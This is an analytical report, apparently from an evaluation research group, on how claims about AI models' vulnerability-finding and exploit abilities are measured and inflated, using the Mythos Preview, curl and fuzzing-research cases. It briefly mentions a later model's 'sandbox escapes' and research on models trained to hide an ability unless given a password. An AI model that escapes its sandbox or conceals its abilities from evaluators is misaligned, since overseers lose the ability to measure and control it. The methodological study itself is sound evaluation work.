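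Some of the early disagreement arose because people were testing different models under the same name. Epoch AI explains that an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version that Glasswing's partners received in April was much stronger. Several of the older benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so the stronger version had little room to score higher. Critics who saw no gap could therefore have read their test results correctly and still been wrong about the model Anthropic had announced.

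Of all the comparison claims, the one about exploits has held up best.

### curl's five "confirmed" vulnerabilities

Discovery is harder to judge, and the best-known sceptical evidence comes from curl. In May, Stenberg described a Mythos scan of the project. Stenberg had expected direct access to the model, but after weeks of delay, someone else with access ran the scan and sent a report. It covered about 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

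The curl team spent several hours on the five reported vulnerabilities. They accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, classed another as an ordinary bug, and rejected three because curl's documentation already described the behaviour. Epoch AI counts the other four as false positives. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier AI tools. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

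The result is a reason to be wary of the word "confirmed", which here meant only that the AI had checked its own work. It also shows that a rate measured across many projects may not apply to one. If 90.6% of the model's reports were real problems by curl's standards, three or more out of five would be false less than 1% of the time. Curl's stricter standards probably explain part of the difference, since an outside firm might have counted some behaviour as a real problem even though curl had documented it. Careful earlier audits may also explain part of it, because when few flaws remain, false reports make up a larger share of any scanner's output.

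The curl scan is much weaker as a comparison between models. Earlier tools had already found the easier bugs, as Stenberg acknowledges. They also had months, while Mythos had one scan. Stenberg, who was given the scan for free, didn't ask what it cost or how many runs it involved, and nobody has published either figure.

Epoch AI inferred from the small yield that earlier tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. Later discoveries make it unlikely that the code was nearly free of vulnerabilities. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that curl's October release would fix 22 more, including one significant enough that the project moved the release forward. By mid-November, Stenberg counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for the year. Some may be in code written after the May scan, but the scan very likely missed many others.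 Perhaps the model couldn't find them, or a single scan was too little effort to show what it could do.

One of Stenberg's readers suggested that a better test would be to run Mythos on an older version of curl and compare its finds with what the other tools had found there. Stenberg left that to others. The test would remove the disadvantage of running after the other tools, although the model's training data might include descriptions of the published flaws.

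### A better model or a bigger search?

Glasswing's partners give a far more favourable account than Stenberg does. Mozilla credits Mythos Preview with finding 271 Firefox bugs, which Anthropic says is more than ten times as many as Mozilla found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. The increase is more impressive because Opus 4.6 had the first chance at the easy bugs. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no entirely new classes of flaw.

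Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic's summary doesn't give the rate. Microsoft provided much weaker evidence. It said only that its number of new patches would keep growing for some time, without saying how much of the growth came from Mythos Preview.

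Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. That is a weekly rate, and it isn't adjusted for the number of runs or their cost. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to the project, and a company that starts searching much harder will find more flaws even with the previous year's model.

Epoch AI's main reservation is that the effect of Mythos Preview is hard to separate from that of the surge in spending. It counted published flaws of high and critical severity from 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 average in April and 262% more in May. The rise coincided with both the model's release and the surge in spending. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly a large advance in exploit development, but that it was unclear how much better it was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It thought the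 model's practical advantage in discovery probably came more from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

Anthropic's test on 7,000 entry points comes closest to separating the two explanations, because each model got one run per entry point. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused basic crashes in 150 to 175 cases and somewhat worse ones in about 100. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at these two levels, two to four times as many as either older model, depending on whether the 150 to 175 cases include the 100 worse ones.

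The ten hijacked programs show a clearer difference in kind. Each older model's best result was a single crash at the third of five severity levels. If Opus 4.6 had been equally good, the chance of all ten hijacks going to Mythos Preview would have been about one in a thousand. But Mythos Preview succeeded in only ten of 7,000 runs, or one in 700, so it is accurate to report either that it can hijack fully patched programs or that it fails to do so in 99.9% of runs.

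The test fixes the number of runs but not their cost. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many tokens each model used or what the runs cost. If a run with Mythos Preview cost four times as much as one with Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview's lead in basic crashes could disappear on an equal budget. Opus 4.6 might still be unable to produce the hijacks, however many runs it got. The test also mixes discovery with exploitation, because the score depends on how severe a crash the model can produce.

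The claim that Mythos is no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities has even less support. In June, Schneier wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better, but in the same post he complained that Anthropic was withholding the details. Without those details, nobody can establish that the models are equal either. AISLE's small models recognised some of the same flaws, but only after people had picked out the relevant code.

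On this evidence, Mythos Preview probably found more flaws per run than Opus 4.6. How much more it found per dollar is unknown and cannot be worked out from the counts of flaws from Glasswing.

### Later models

In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which it described as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at tasks such as developing exploits. On Irregular's long attack scenarios, Epoch AI lists average success rates of 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 28% in Irregular's tests, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 59% on a slightly different set of scenarios.

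Mythos Preview's lead over publicly known models in this kind of work was therefore real but brief. Cheng and colleagues had predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would become widely available within six to 12 months. Other models' quick progress doesn't show that the April claims were exaggerated, since a model can be well ahead in April and behind by September.

In November, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Anthropic had found its newest Mythos model even better at finding vulnerabilities. This is evidence of continued progress, but it comes from the developer and concerns a different model. It doesn't show how many of the flaws found in the spring would also have been found by Opus 4.6 on the same budget.

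## Where does legitimate elicitation end and overfitting begin?

Giving a bug-finding agent a debugger is ordinary elicitation, while telling it where a known flaw is would defeat the purpose of most tests. Many adjustments fall between these extremes, and whether one is fair often depends on what the tester then claims.

### Five criteria

Five criteria could help to separate elicitation from overfitting. Each rules out some abuses, but a misleading result can satisfy any one of them.

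| Criterion | Question | A misleading result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Would a real user or attacker have the same information? | A tester rewords a prompt 20 times and keeps the version that happens to suit the benchmark |
| Transfer | Does the gain carry over to new tasks? | A tester names the faulty function, on old and new tasks alike |
| Timing | Did the tester fix the method before the final test? | A tester plans from the start to run ten sweeps and publish the best |
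| Equal effort | Did every compared system get the same effort? | Developers tune two agents equally hard on the test tasks, and both scores come out too high |
| Full count | Does the claim count every try? | A tester reports all 100 runs but not that a person had already picked out the faulty file |

The criteria can also rule out good work. A maintainer who tunes an agent to one library benefits even if the improvement doesn't transfer to other software. A tester who discovers during the final test that the agent's debugger never started has good reason to change the method.

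Equal effort is hard to define, because the same token budget may bring out much less of one model's ability than of another's. A small budget holds newer models back more than older ones. Among models from the past year, AISI's estimate of the trend in cyber ability is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

A claim that an AI found a vulnerability at least once needs the fewest safeguards, though "the AI found it" is misleading if a person had told the agent where to look. A claim about how often an AI finds vulnerabilities needs realism, transfer, timing and a full count. A comparison needs all four, plus equal effort on each system compared.

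### Retries and selection

Running an agent a thousand times on one program and using a reliable crash detector to discard the failures isn't overfitting, because nobody adjusts anything between runs and an attacker with a copy of the program can do the same. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes used pass@10, which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, in their joint test of OpenAI's o1 model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Their reason was much the same, that users who can easily check whether an agent has succeeded can keep trying until it does.

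The attacker must also be able to afford the runs. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, gives a rough yardstick, although it is meant for protecting the models themselves. It describes non-state attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000, so such a group could pay for dozens of similar searches. The single-run rate is still the better guide for attacks on someone else's running server, where failures may raise an alarm.

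A thousand retries are therefore legitimate evidence that "this model can find the flaw, given a thousand runs", but not that "this model finds such flaws", which leaves out the count. Barnes, the founder of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a rule that avoids relying on one lucky success, which METR helped draft for an early safety threshold at Anthropic. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least 10% of the time, with about $1,000 of computing per task. An agent with a 10% success rate has a better than even chance of succeeding within seven runs, while one that succeeds once in a thousand runs needs about 700 for the same chance.

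A person who picks one good report out of a hundred is doing by hand what a crash detector does automatically. The selection is legitimate if the person doesn't know the answer beforehand, but the result should be credited to the agent and the reviewer together. Reading all hundred reports would take about 42 hours at 25 minutes each, the pace of Xiong and Zhang's labellers on Java warnings, and the effort reported for the find should include that time.

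On a benchmark, a reviewer who knows the flaw can always recognise the right report. The score is then pass@100 with every false positive removed, which no user hunting for unknown flaws could match. A fair test would give the reviewer reports on unfamiliar programs, some without any flaw, and count how often the chosen report is right. This problem doesn't weaken a claim that a model found a flaw at least once, as o3 did with the new Linux flaw that Heelan noticed among its outputs.

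### Hints and custom prompts

Telling the model the bug's class is harder to judge, because a user who doesn't know the class can still try each one in turn. The hint is then realistic, but using it takes more runs.

Suppose that naming the right vulnerability class raises an agent's success rate from 2% to 8% per run, and that a prompt naming the wrong class never works. A user who doesn't know the class and spreads the runs evenly over ten classes will succeed in 0.8% of them, which is worse than giving no hint. With three classes, the rate is 2.7%, which is better than giving no hint. The hint helps such a user only if it multiplies the success rate by more than the number of classes to try, so in this example it helps only when there are fewer than four.

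XBOW came close to this procedure when it searched each web application for several types of flaw. A rate from such a search is fair if it includes the runs that looked for the wrong type, but Heelan's 8% includes no such runs.

The hint may need no such correction when the flaw is already known. Fang and colleagues gave their agent public descriptions of the flaws. An attacker exploiting an unpatched system would also have these descriptions, so using them was legitimate for a claim about exploiting published flaws.

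A separate prompt for each target can also be realistic. Before searching an unfamiliar program, a security researcher reads the documentation, learns how to build the software and works out where an attacker could supply data. Putting this information into the prompt is fair if the claim is about an expert working with an agent. If the expert spends two hours on each of 40 programs, the result reflects 80 hours of expert work. A fair comparison would give a rival system the same help.

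Elicitation becomes overfitting when the person writing the advice for the model knows the flaw or has read the failed runs, because even advice that sounds general can then contain part of the answer. On a benchmark of published flaws, it is hard to show that the writer's knowledge had no influence.

One solution is to let the model write the prompts, as AISLE's nano-analyzer does with its briefing on each file. The briefings differ, but the same method produces them for every file and needs no extra human work on new software. A score with such prompts can fairly estimate the system's success rate, provided nobody tuned the briefing method on the test tasks.

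### Repairs noticed in the logs

In the joint US AISI and UK AISI test of o1, the early version of the model often made mistakes when calling tools and formatting its output. Staff looked for such problems on a development set (tasks for finding and fixing faults) and adjusted the prompts and environments before running the full evaluation. Some problems remained, so they returned to the development set, reduced the errors and ran the full evaluation again.

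A strict timing rule would have made the first full run final, and the score would partly have measured o1's formatting. US AISI and UK AISI argue that their process better represents real use, where people have time to learn how to get good results from a model. This is a good argument for repairs that would help on almost any task. The staff also worked out the later fixes on the development set instead of writing a fix for each failed test task. When testers make a repair after a full run, publishing the scores from before and after shows how much the repair contributed.

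Some repairs are less clear-cut. The American tests stopped every shell command after 180 seconds. Suppose a log shows that this limit cut off a fuzzer that needed an hour. Raising the limit only for the failed tasks would be unfair, but raising it for every task and every model would be fair, because the tester could justify that change without knowing which tasks it would help.

Testers can also mistake a real failure for a technical fault. METR warns that correcting failures during a test can overstate the model's ability if some of them reflect its real limits. If an agent calls the debugger with the wrong arguments, the tool description might be badly written, or the model might be unable to use the debugger correctly.

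Even correct repairs can bias a score if testers look for errors only in failed runs. In METR's (2024) example protocol, someone reads every run that scored below the maximum and works out why. The European Commission's code similarly requires developers to pay for engineers who can fix bugs and refusals behind "artificially lowered capability estimates", according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Both documents also call for checks that could expose false successes, such as those due to memorised answers or spurious correlations. But a team short of time may well review only the failures, leaving any false successes in the score.

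In their review of CyberGym, Ding and Wu corrected scoring errors in both directions, which lowered the agent's score from 85.3% to 80.1%. Restoring only the wrongly rejected successes would have raised it to 86.7%, further from the corrected score, even though each of those corrections would have been justified.

### Tuning and training on separate tasks

The cleanest way to tune an agent is to pick the best scaffold on tasks that are separate from the final test. METR suggests three sets of tasks: one for working on improvements, one for measuring progress during development, and one for the final score. Developers can use the second set to check, before the final test, whether they have overfit to the tasks they work on every day.

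METR reasoned similarly when it measured how much its elicitation had improved AI agents, and used new tasks because the old ones had influenced its scaffolds. But it warns that the new tasks may have been at a difficulty level that particularly suited the best GPT-4 agents, which would exaggerate the gain. Developers can't fit a scaffold to tasks they haven't seen, but those tasks can still be unrepresentative.

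If the tasks are a fair sample, the winning scaffold's score on the final set supports a claim about how often that configuration succeeds. To compare models fairly, the tester would also have to search for a good scaffold for each one. In the joint test, o1 solved 45% of the Cybench puzzles when given ten tries at each, while the best comparison model solved 35%, a difference of four puzzles out of 40. The averages for a single try were 35% and 30%. But US AISI and UK AISI had adapted their agent to o1's faults, which may have given o1 an advantage, or may only have removed a handicap that the other models never had. They warn that scaffolds can suit some models better than others and that their results can't provide a reliable comparison.

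Training the model on similar challenges may teach it a skill instead of revealing one it already had. With an ordinary model, a rise in the score after training could come from either. *The Elicitation Game* avoids this ambiguity by using models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Because the researchers knew the ability was there, they could measure how well different methods brought it out.

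If attackers can train the model too, the distinction matters little for a claim about what they could do. Anyone with enough computing power can train a freely downloadable model such as GLM-5.3. Attackers can train a closed model only as far as the developer allows, unless they steal it. For a claim about the model that customers can buy, training is legitimate elicitation only if customers get the trained version.

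Barnes considers it important to train and build scaffolds on development tasks from the same distribution as the final ones, meaning the same kinds of tasks in similar proportions. Testers are then less likely to miss an ability, but applying what the agent learned may be easier on the test than in practice. An agent trained on one set of hacking puzzles may do well on another and still struggle with a large program written for ordinary use.

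### Does a fitted score give an upper bound?

People who disagree about these cases often want different things from a test. Safety evaluators want to know the most a model could do, because missing a dangerous ability may do much more harm than overstating it, while people who compare models need estimates that are right on average. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The statement is a reason for caution, but it isn't an estimate of how often Astra succeeds.

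UK AISI sets token budgets according to what it wants to measure. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it used a simple scaffold and limited each task to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models released at different times. AISI says this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate how long a task they could handle. AISI allows far larger budgets in its simulated network attacks, which are meant to show how far a model can get.

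The safety evaluators are right that decisions should reflect how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm. If missing a danger is ten times as bad, precautions are worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. This justifies acting on weaker evidence, but it doesn't justify accepting an inflated score, because someone who doesn't know how much the score is inflated can't use it to judge that probability.

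Under METR's protocol, testers first measure the model's performance, then separately adjust the result for what further elicitation or training might add, and only then compare it with a safety threshold. A buyer could use the measured score, and a safety team could use the adjusted one.

The safety evaluators reasonably reply that an unadjusted score is not neutral if the testers barely tried. Such a score may be an unbiased estimate of how a badly configured agent performs, but that isn't what most readers want to know. Both sides therefore need strong elicitation, but they disagree about how far claims should go beyond what the tests have demonstrated.

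Safety evaluators want an upper bound on what a model can do, and an overfitted score doesn't provide one. In the earlier example, the best of 20 scaffolds scored 65% on the benchmark but would solve only 50% of new tasks. Another team might build a scaffold for the same model that solves 80% of new tasks. The 65% overstates how well the original scaffold works, but it could still be lower than what the model can achieve with a better one.

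A tester can get closer to a real upper bound on an agent's skill by giving the agent every advantage and seeing whether it still fails. If the tester names the faulty function and the class of bug, allows a thousand runs, and the agent never produces a working exploit, an attacker with the same model but less information will probably do no better.

This inference has two weaknesses. First, the extra help may hinder the agent, for example if an isolated function leaves out code that the agent needs to understand the flaw. Second, a thousand failures only put the 95% upper limit on the success rate at 0.3% per run, and at that rate an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another thousand runs. To be 95% confident that this chance is no more than 10%, the tester would need about 28,000 runs without a success, and the result would apply only to the configuration tested.

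Training doesn't guarantee an upper bound on a model's ability either. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives some mundane reasons why training may fail to bring out an ability. A model might perform better with strategies no human would use than by imitating human examples, or it might need more examples than the testers have.

METR uses a less ambitious standard, asking whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's score on the test tasks. If so, the elicitation was too weak. Otherwise, the score is probably near what people can achieve for now, though a new technique could change that within months. METR also relied on a wide margin, judging in 2024 that a substantial risk of catastrophe from autonomous AI was unlikely if a model scored below the equivalent of one hour of human work. It did not specify which safety measures higher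 scores would require.

### What the guidance requires

The European Commission's code defines elicitation as work that helps testers accurately measure the full range of what a model can "likely" attain. The standard is demanding, but it doesn't justify a score that no real user or attacker could reach. The table compares the code with METR's and AISI's protocols.

| Criterion | METR | AISI | European Commission |
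|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Adjusts scores for the threat | Considers attackers' skills and resources | Match likely attackers and the expected use |
| Transfer | Separate test tasks | Allow for differences between tuning and test data, and prevent leaks | Separate training and test data, and document differences from real conditions |
| Timing | Tune before the final test, but correct some faults later | Set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot | No explicit rule for fixing the method in advance |
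| Equal effort | No explicit rule | Consistent practices across teams | Rigorous tests and a safety margin when comparing with a reference model |
| Full count | Average repeated runs | Report negative results internally | Large enough samples and repeated tests |

All three address transfer in some form. They are less specific about equal effort, understandably, since their main purpose is to find dangerous abilities, not to rank models. But unequal effort can also cause a safety failure. Under the code, a developer can avoid some duties, including external evaluation, if it shows that a new model is as safe as an earlier reference model. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. If the developer elicited the reference model well and the new one badly, a more dangerous model could pass as equally safe.

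METR's rule is the most precise of the three about how to count repeated runs. A developer that needs to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold can keep running the tasks until the confidence interval falls below it. However, the calculation must correct for early stopping, because a developer that stops as soon as the result looks reassuring will sometimes stop on a lucky one. AISI's researchers share negative results with one another, which prevents duplicated work but doesn't let outsiders count the failures.

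Company policies are less specific. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, but its main text sets no procedure for elicitation and doesn't explicitly adopt any of the five criteria. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The policy's thresholds also concern biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, not finding vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes elicitation techniques as an area of continuing investment for risks that don't yet meet the company's criteria for tracking.

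In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI recommends that reports state which claim the test is meant to examine and what evidence shows that the result is valid. It treats capability elicitation as one of three types of claim. Specifying the claim is sensible because a thousand retries or a hint may be fair for one claim but not for another. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, comes closest to an equal-effort rule by recommending consistent testing protocols across models alongside proper elicitation.

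The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight AI companies disclose with the European code's elicitation requirement. It records practices such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Both are legitimate ways to avoid underestimating a model.

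The best-practice guide by NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government evaluators, does not cover scaffold design in detail and refers readers to METR's protocol and other sources. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for preregistering AI evaluations and reporting the results. Two of the researchers work at the European Commission's AI Office.

Preregistration can allow repairs. Before the final test, an evaluator could publish a rule that staff may fix any tool that fails for technical reasons, provided they apply the fix to every model, rerun all the tasks and report both sets of scores. The evaluator could then repair a broken debugger but not rewrite the prompt for each task the agent failed.

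## Which checks show whether a claim is inflated?

A score of 60% could come from a tester's only run or the best of fifty, and readers need other evidence, such as a dated plan, a log or a control test, to tell which. Researchers who build fuzzers faced this problem years before those who build AI agents, because fuzzers also rely on chance and their developers also want to show that their tools beat older ones.

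### What went wrong in fuzzing research

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, reviewed 32 papers on fuzzing and found problems with the experiments in every one. They then used more than 50,000 hours of processor time to run their own experiments with AFL, a widely used fuzzer, and a newer variant called AFLFast.

One target was nm, a small program for inspecting compiled files. In a single run each, the fuzzers AFL and AFLFast found just over 1,200 and around 800 inputs that crashed it, respectively. Over 30 runs, the medians were 400 for AFL and nearly 1,250 for AFLFast, so the single runs gave the wrong ranking. Nearly three-fifths of the papers seemed to compare single runs.

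The settings affected the results as much as luck did. A fuzzer starts from example files, which it then alters. AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashes in nm when it started from an empty file, but 24 when it started from a small non-empty one. AFL found 23 from the same non-empty file. In another test on nm, AFL was ahead after six hours, but AFLFast was ahead after 24 hours.

Counting crashes as bugs inflated results even more. AFL calls a crash "unique" if the program took a new path to reach it. Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 such crashes in one program, then applied the developers' later patches to see which crashes each patch stopped. Nine patches stopped them all, so each bug had produced an average of more than 6,000 "unique" crashes.

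Klees and colleagues recommended running each fuzzer many times (they used 30) for at least 24 hours per run, comparing it with a relevant rival tool, counting how many known bugs it finds, and using a statistical test. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, later checked whether researchers had followed this advice. They reviewed 150 papers, chosen at random from the 289 fuzzing papers they found from seven leading conferences between 2018 and 2023.

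| Practice | Share of the 150 papers |
|---|---|
| At least one experiment lasting 24 hours | 56% |
| Fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment | 55% |
| No statistical test | 63% |
| No measure of uncertainty | 73% |
| A relevant rival, or the tool's own predecessor, left out | 23% |

Even the papers that used a statistical test often had too few runs for it to work. With three runs per fuzzer, the usual test can never reach the 5% threshold, because even if every run of one fuzzer beats every run of the other, chance alone would separate them that completely one time in ten.

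The counts of published vulnerabilities were unreliable too. Of the 150 papers, 59 claimed 662 CVEs between them. Schloegel and colleagues looked up 339 of these and found that developers had fixed or acknowledged 43%. Maintainers had ignored 20%. Some of those were in projects that had been inactive for years or had hardly any users, and one maintainer called such entries "fuzzer fake CVEs". Another 11% were invalid, for example because they were duplicates. The remaining 26% had no public details, and excluding them raises the share fixed or acknowledged to 58%.

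Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce eight papers and could not fully support the claims. They had picked papers that caught their attention during the review, so the eight don't show how common such failures are. One described MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for inputs that exhaust a program's memory. Its developers had lowered one target's memory limit without saying so in the paper, and the claimed crashes did not occur with the normal limit. On three targets, MemLock found many more "unique" crashes than the fuzzer AFL, but these came from only three bugs, while AFL found four. Six of MemLock's CVEs referred to a single bug.

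A conference had already given MemLock's code a badge for being available and reusable, but such a badge doesn't mean that anyone has reproduced the results.

Practice has improved since 2018, though unevenly. In the older sample, 11 of 32 papers used runs shorter than five or six hours; in the later one, only 27% used runs shorter than 23 hours. Most researchers now publish their code. The statistics were still poor in 2023, when the survey ends. Tests of AI agents have repeated some of these mistakes. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets for repairing vulnerabilities and found that most had at least one of the faults they identified.

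### A plan and a log

Preregistration is the most direct protection against choosing a favourable result. Before the final test, the tester records the tasks, the configuration, the number of runs, the success check, the reasons for excluding a run and which figure will be the headline result, then deposits this plan somewhere that dates it. Readers can then compare the plan with the published report and see whether, for example, the report gives a best-of-ten result instead of the planned average.

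A preregistered plan can also commit the tester to a poor measure. Groß, for example, might have planned to count every report from Fuzzilli and Big Sleep that was labelled as a vulnerability, and learned only later how many were duplicates. Groß would then have had to publish both that count and the one without duplicates, and explain the change.

If a public list of targets might help attackers, bug hunters can publish a hash of the plan and release the plan itself once the maintainers have patched the flaws.

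If the tester publishes a log of every run with its configuration, token use and outcome, readers can calculate pass@1, pass@k or the best sweep for themselves. A log of OpenAI's 16 runs per challenge would show what the company meant by the "best set". But the tester could leave runs out of the log. Numbering the runs automatically helps, since a deleted run leaves a gap, and an outside auditor could compare the tokens in the log with the tokens on the bill.

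The log also needs to record what information the agent had. Le and colleagues, who provide a reporting checklist for benchmark designers, argue that a success rate has meaning only relative to the information that the agent's set-up makes available. The faults they describe suggest recording details such as whether the prompt explains how to build the program, whether the agent can reach the internet or the project's change history, and when a run times out.

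### Intervals for repeated runs

A confidence interval shows how much of a score could be luck, but the simplest formulas assume that every result is independent. Five runs on one flaw are not independent tests of skill at exploiting flaws, because an agent that exploits a flaw once will often do so again.

T-Agent succeeded in 16 of 200 runs on CVE-Bench, all on the same four of 40 flaws. Treating the 200 runs as independent gives a success rate of 8%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 12%. A better method is to average the five runs on each flaw and calculate the interval from the 40 averages:

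standard error = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the averages and n is the number of flaws. The interval, roughly 1.96 standard errors on either side, now runs from about 0% to 16%. Adding flaws would narrow it, but fifty runs per flaw instead of five would barely do so, since most of the uncertainty comes from which flaws happen to be in the benchmark. The wider interval is necessary only when a claim extends beyond these 40 flaws to others of the same kind.

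Flaws in the same project can also resemble each other. If most of a benchmark's tasks come from two programs, even the wider interval is too narrow for a claim about software in general.

### Controls

A control shows what score a test would give if the skill were missing. The natural control for false alarms is patched code. The tester runs the same agent with the same prompt on the patched code and counts how often the agent still reports the flaw. This test exposed the false alarms of Fort's small models. Ideally, the grader doesn't know which version each report came from. An incomplete patch can spoil this control, because the reported flaw may still be there.

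A positive control checks that the test accepts a correct answer. Le and colleagues admitted a bug to their dataset only if the developers' own patch built, stopped the crash and passed all the tests. They ran each proof of concept ten times because some flaws appear only occasionally. Without this control, a broken scoring program can make a good agent look weak.

Comparing an agent with a simpler baseline that gets the same number of tries shows how much the model contributes. Klees and colleagues sometimes ran the fuzzer AFL with its guidance switched off, so that it altered files blindly. The closest equivalent for an agent is to run its tools without the model.

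A comparison can give each tool the same number of tries and still be unfair if one tool gets more computing resources or preparation. Schloegel and colleagues found eight papers that divided computing resources unequally, and in four of them the new fuzzer got extra preparation time before timing began. An AI agent gets a similar advantage if another model has already written a briefing on the code and the comparison leaves out the tokens used to write it.

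Held-out tasks control for tuning, and fuzzing researchers have also adopted the idea. Schloegel and colleagues cite earlier advice to split benchmarks into development and validation sets.

### Replication by outsiders

Outsiders can repeat a test only on material they can see, so Vidoc Security chose patched flaws from Anthropic's public examples. It selected them for variety rather than number. It graded the results with four verdicts, not just pass or fail, and promised to publish "both the wins and the annoying middle", which is good practice for a company with a product to sell. The technology news site The Decoder noted that neither Vidoc's test nor AISLE's casts doubt on Mythos Preview's overall performance.

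*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a personal blog post, describes a benchmark made from nine flaws on Anthropic's disclosure list. The blogger used the unrepaired version of each program, confirmed that Claude Opus could recognise the flaw when pointed at it, and then had other models search without hints. One strength of the benchmark is that all nine flaws are believed to be too recent for any of the models to have memorised.

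Choosing nine flaws that Mythos had already found favours Mythos, because another model can at best match its result. The test excludes flaws that Mythos missed and others would find. A fairer set would combine flaws found by several models and by people.

Maintainers can replicate findings without setting up an experiment. The developer of radare2, a program for analysing software, received 372 reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, with files that reproduced each problem. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes testing every report and finding no false positives. This puts the 95% upper limit on the scanner's false-alarm rate for this project at about 1%. On curl, four of the scanner's 45 reports described no real problem.

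The developer had fixed everything an OpenAI tool found earlier in the year and concluded that Mythos found "way more". The 372 reports are weaker evidence for that comparison because the OpenAI tool searched months earlier and may have had a smaller budget, and because pancake gives much of the credit to Anthropic's private scaffold.

### Anthropic's logic-bug study

In June 2026, Epoch AI wrote that every benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code was saturated, so a test that leaves room for improvement is valuable. In December, Anthropic published one for logic bugs, which break implicit rules. One such rule is that a compression program must be able to restore the original file.

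The test used 21 known bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, lists nine from SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, three from the compression program zstd and one from a similar program, Brotli. Claude Mythos 5 received the unpatched code and tried four methods:

- **Agentic code review**, in which the model reads the code and looks for flaws.
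- **Informal proofs**, in which it tries to prove that the code obeys a rule and treats each failed step as a possible bug.
- **Symbolic execution**, in which a tool follows the program with unknowns in place of actual values and works out which inputs reach a given point.
- **Fuzzing**, with help from the model.

The model had to work out the rules from the code in the blind trials, while in the informed trials the researchers told it which rule the code broke. Each method got three runs per bug, and a bug counted once if any run found it, so the results are pass@3 scores. The average score for a single run is between a third of the pass@3 score, if each bug found turned up in only one run, and the full pass@3 score, if each turned up in all three.

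| Method | Found blind | Single-run average, blind | Found when told the rule | Single-run average, told the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 of 21 | 17–52% | 20 of 21 | 32–95% |
| Informal proofs | 8 of 21 | 13–38% | 21 of 21 | 33–100% |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 0% | 13 of 21 | 21–62% |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 0% | 1 of 21 | 2–5% |

The claim that code review finds half of all logic bugs overstates a result of 11 bugs found out of 21. Even if the 21 bugs were independent, the 95% interval for this pass@3 score would run from 30% to 74%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because 17 of the bugs come from two programs.

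The results don't show whether code review is better than informal proofs. Both methods searched for the same bugs, so only the bugs that one found and the other missed can indicate which is better. In the case most favourable to code review, it found every bug the proofs found and three more. If the methods were equally good, the same method would still find all three extra bugs one time in four. The evidence that code review is better than fuzzing is much stronger, because its lead of 11 to none would occur by chance only about one time in a thousand.

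Telling the model which rule was broken clearly helped, and the rise from 8 to 21 is unlikely to be due to chance. But the informed scores don't measure discovery, because someone looking for unknown bugs doesn't know which rule the code breaks. They suggest the blind model's main difficulty was finding the right rule to check. A project with a written list of its rules might get results between the two scores, though the model would have to check every rule on the list.

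#### A thousand inputs per run

The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run. An input passed if the patched and unpatched programs gave different results, and the researchers assumed that a passing input came from correct reasoning about the rule. The grader scored the inputs after the run, so the model could not use the scores to guide its search.

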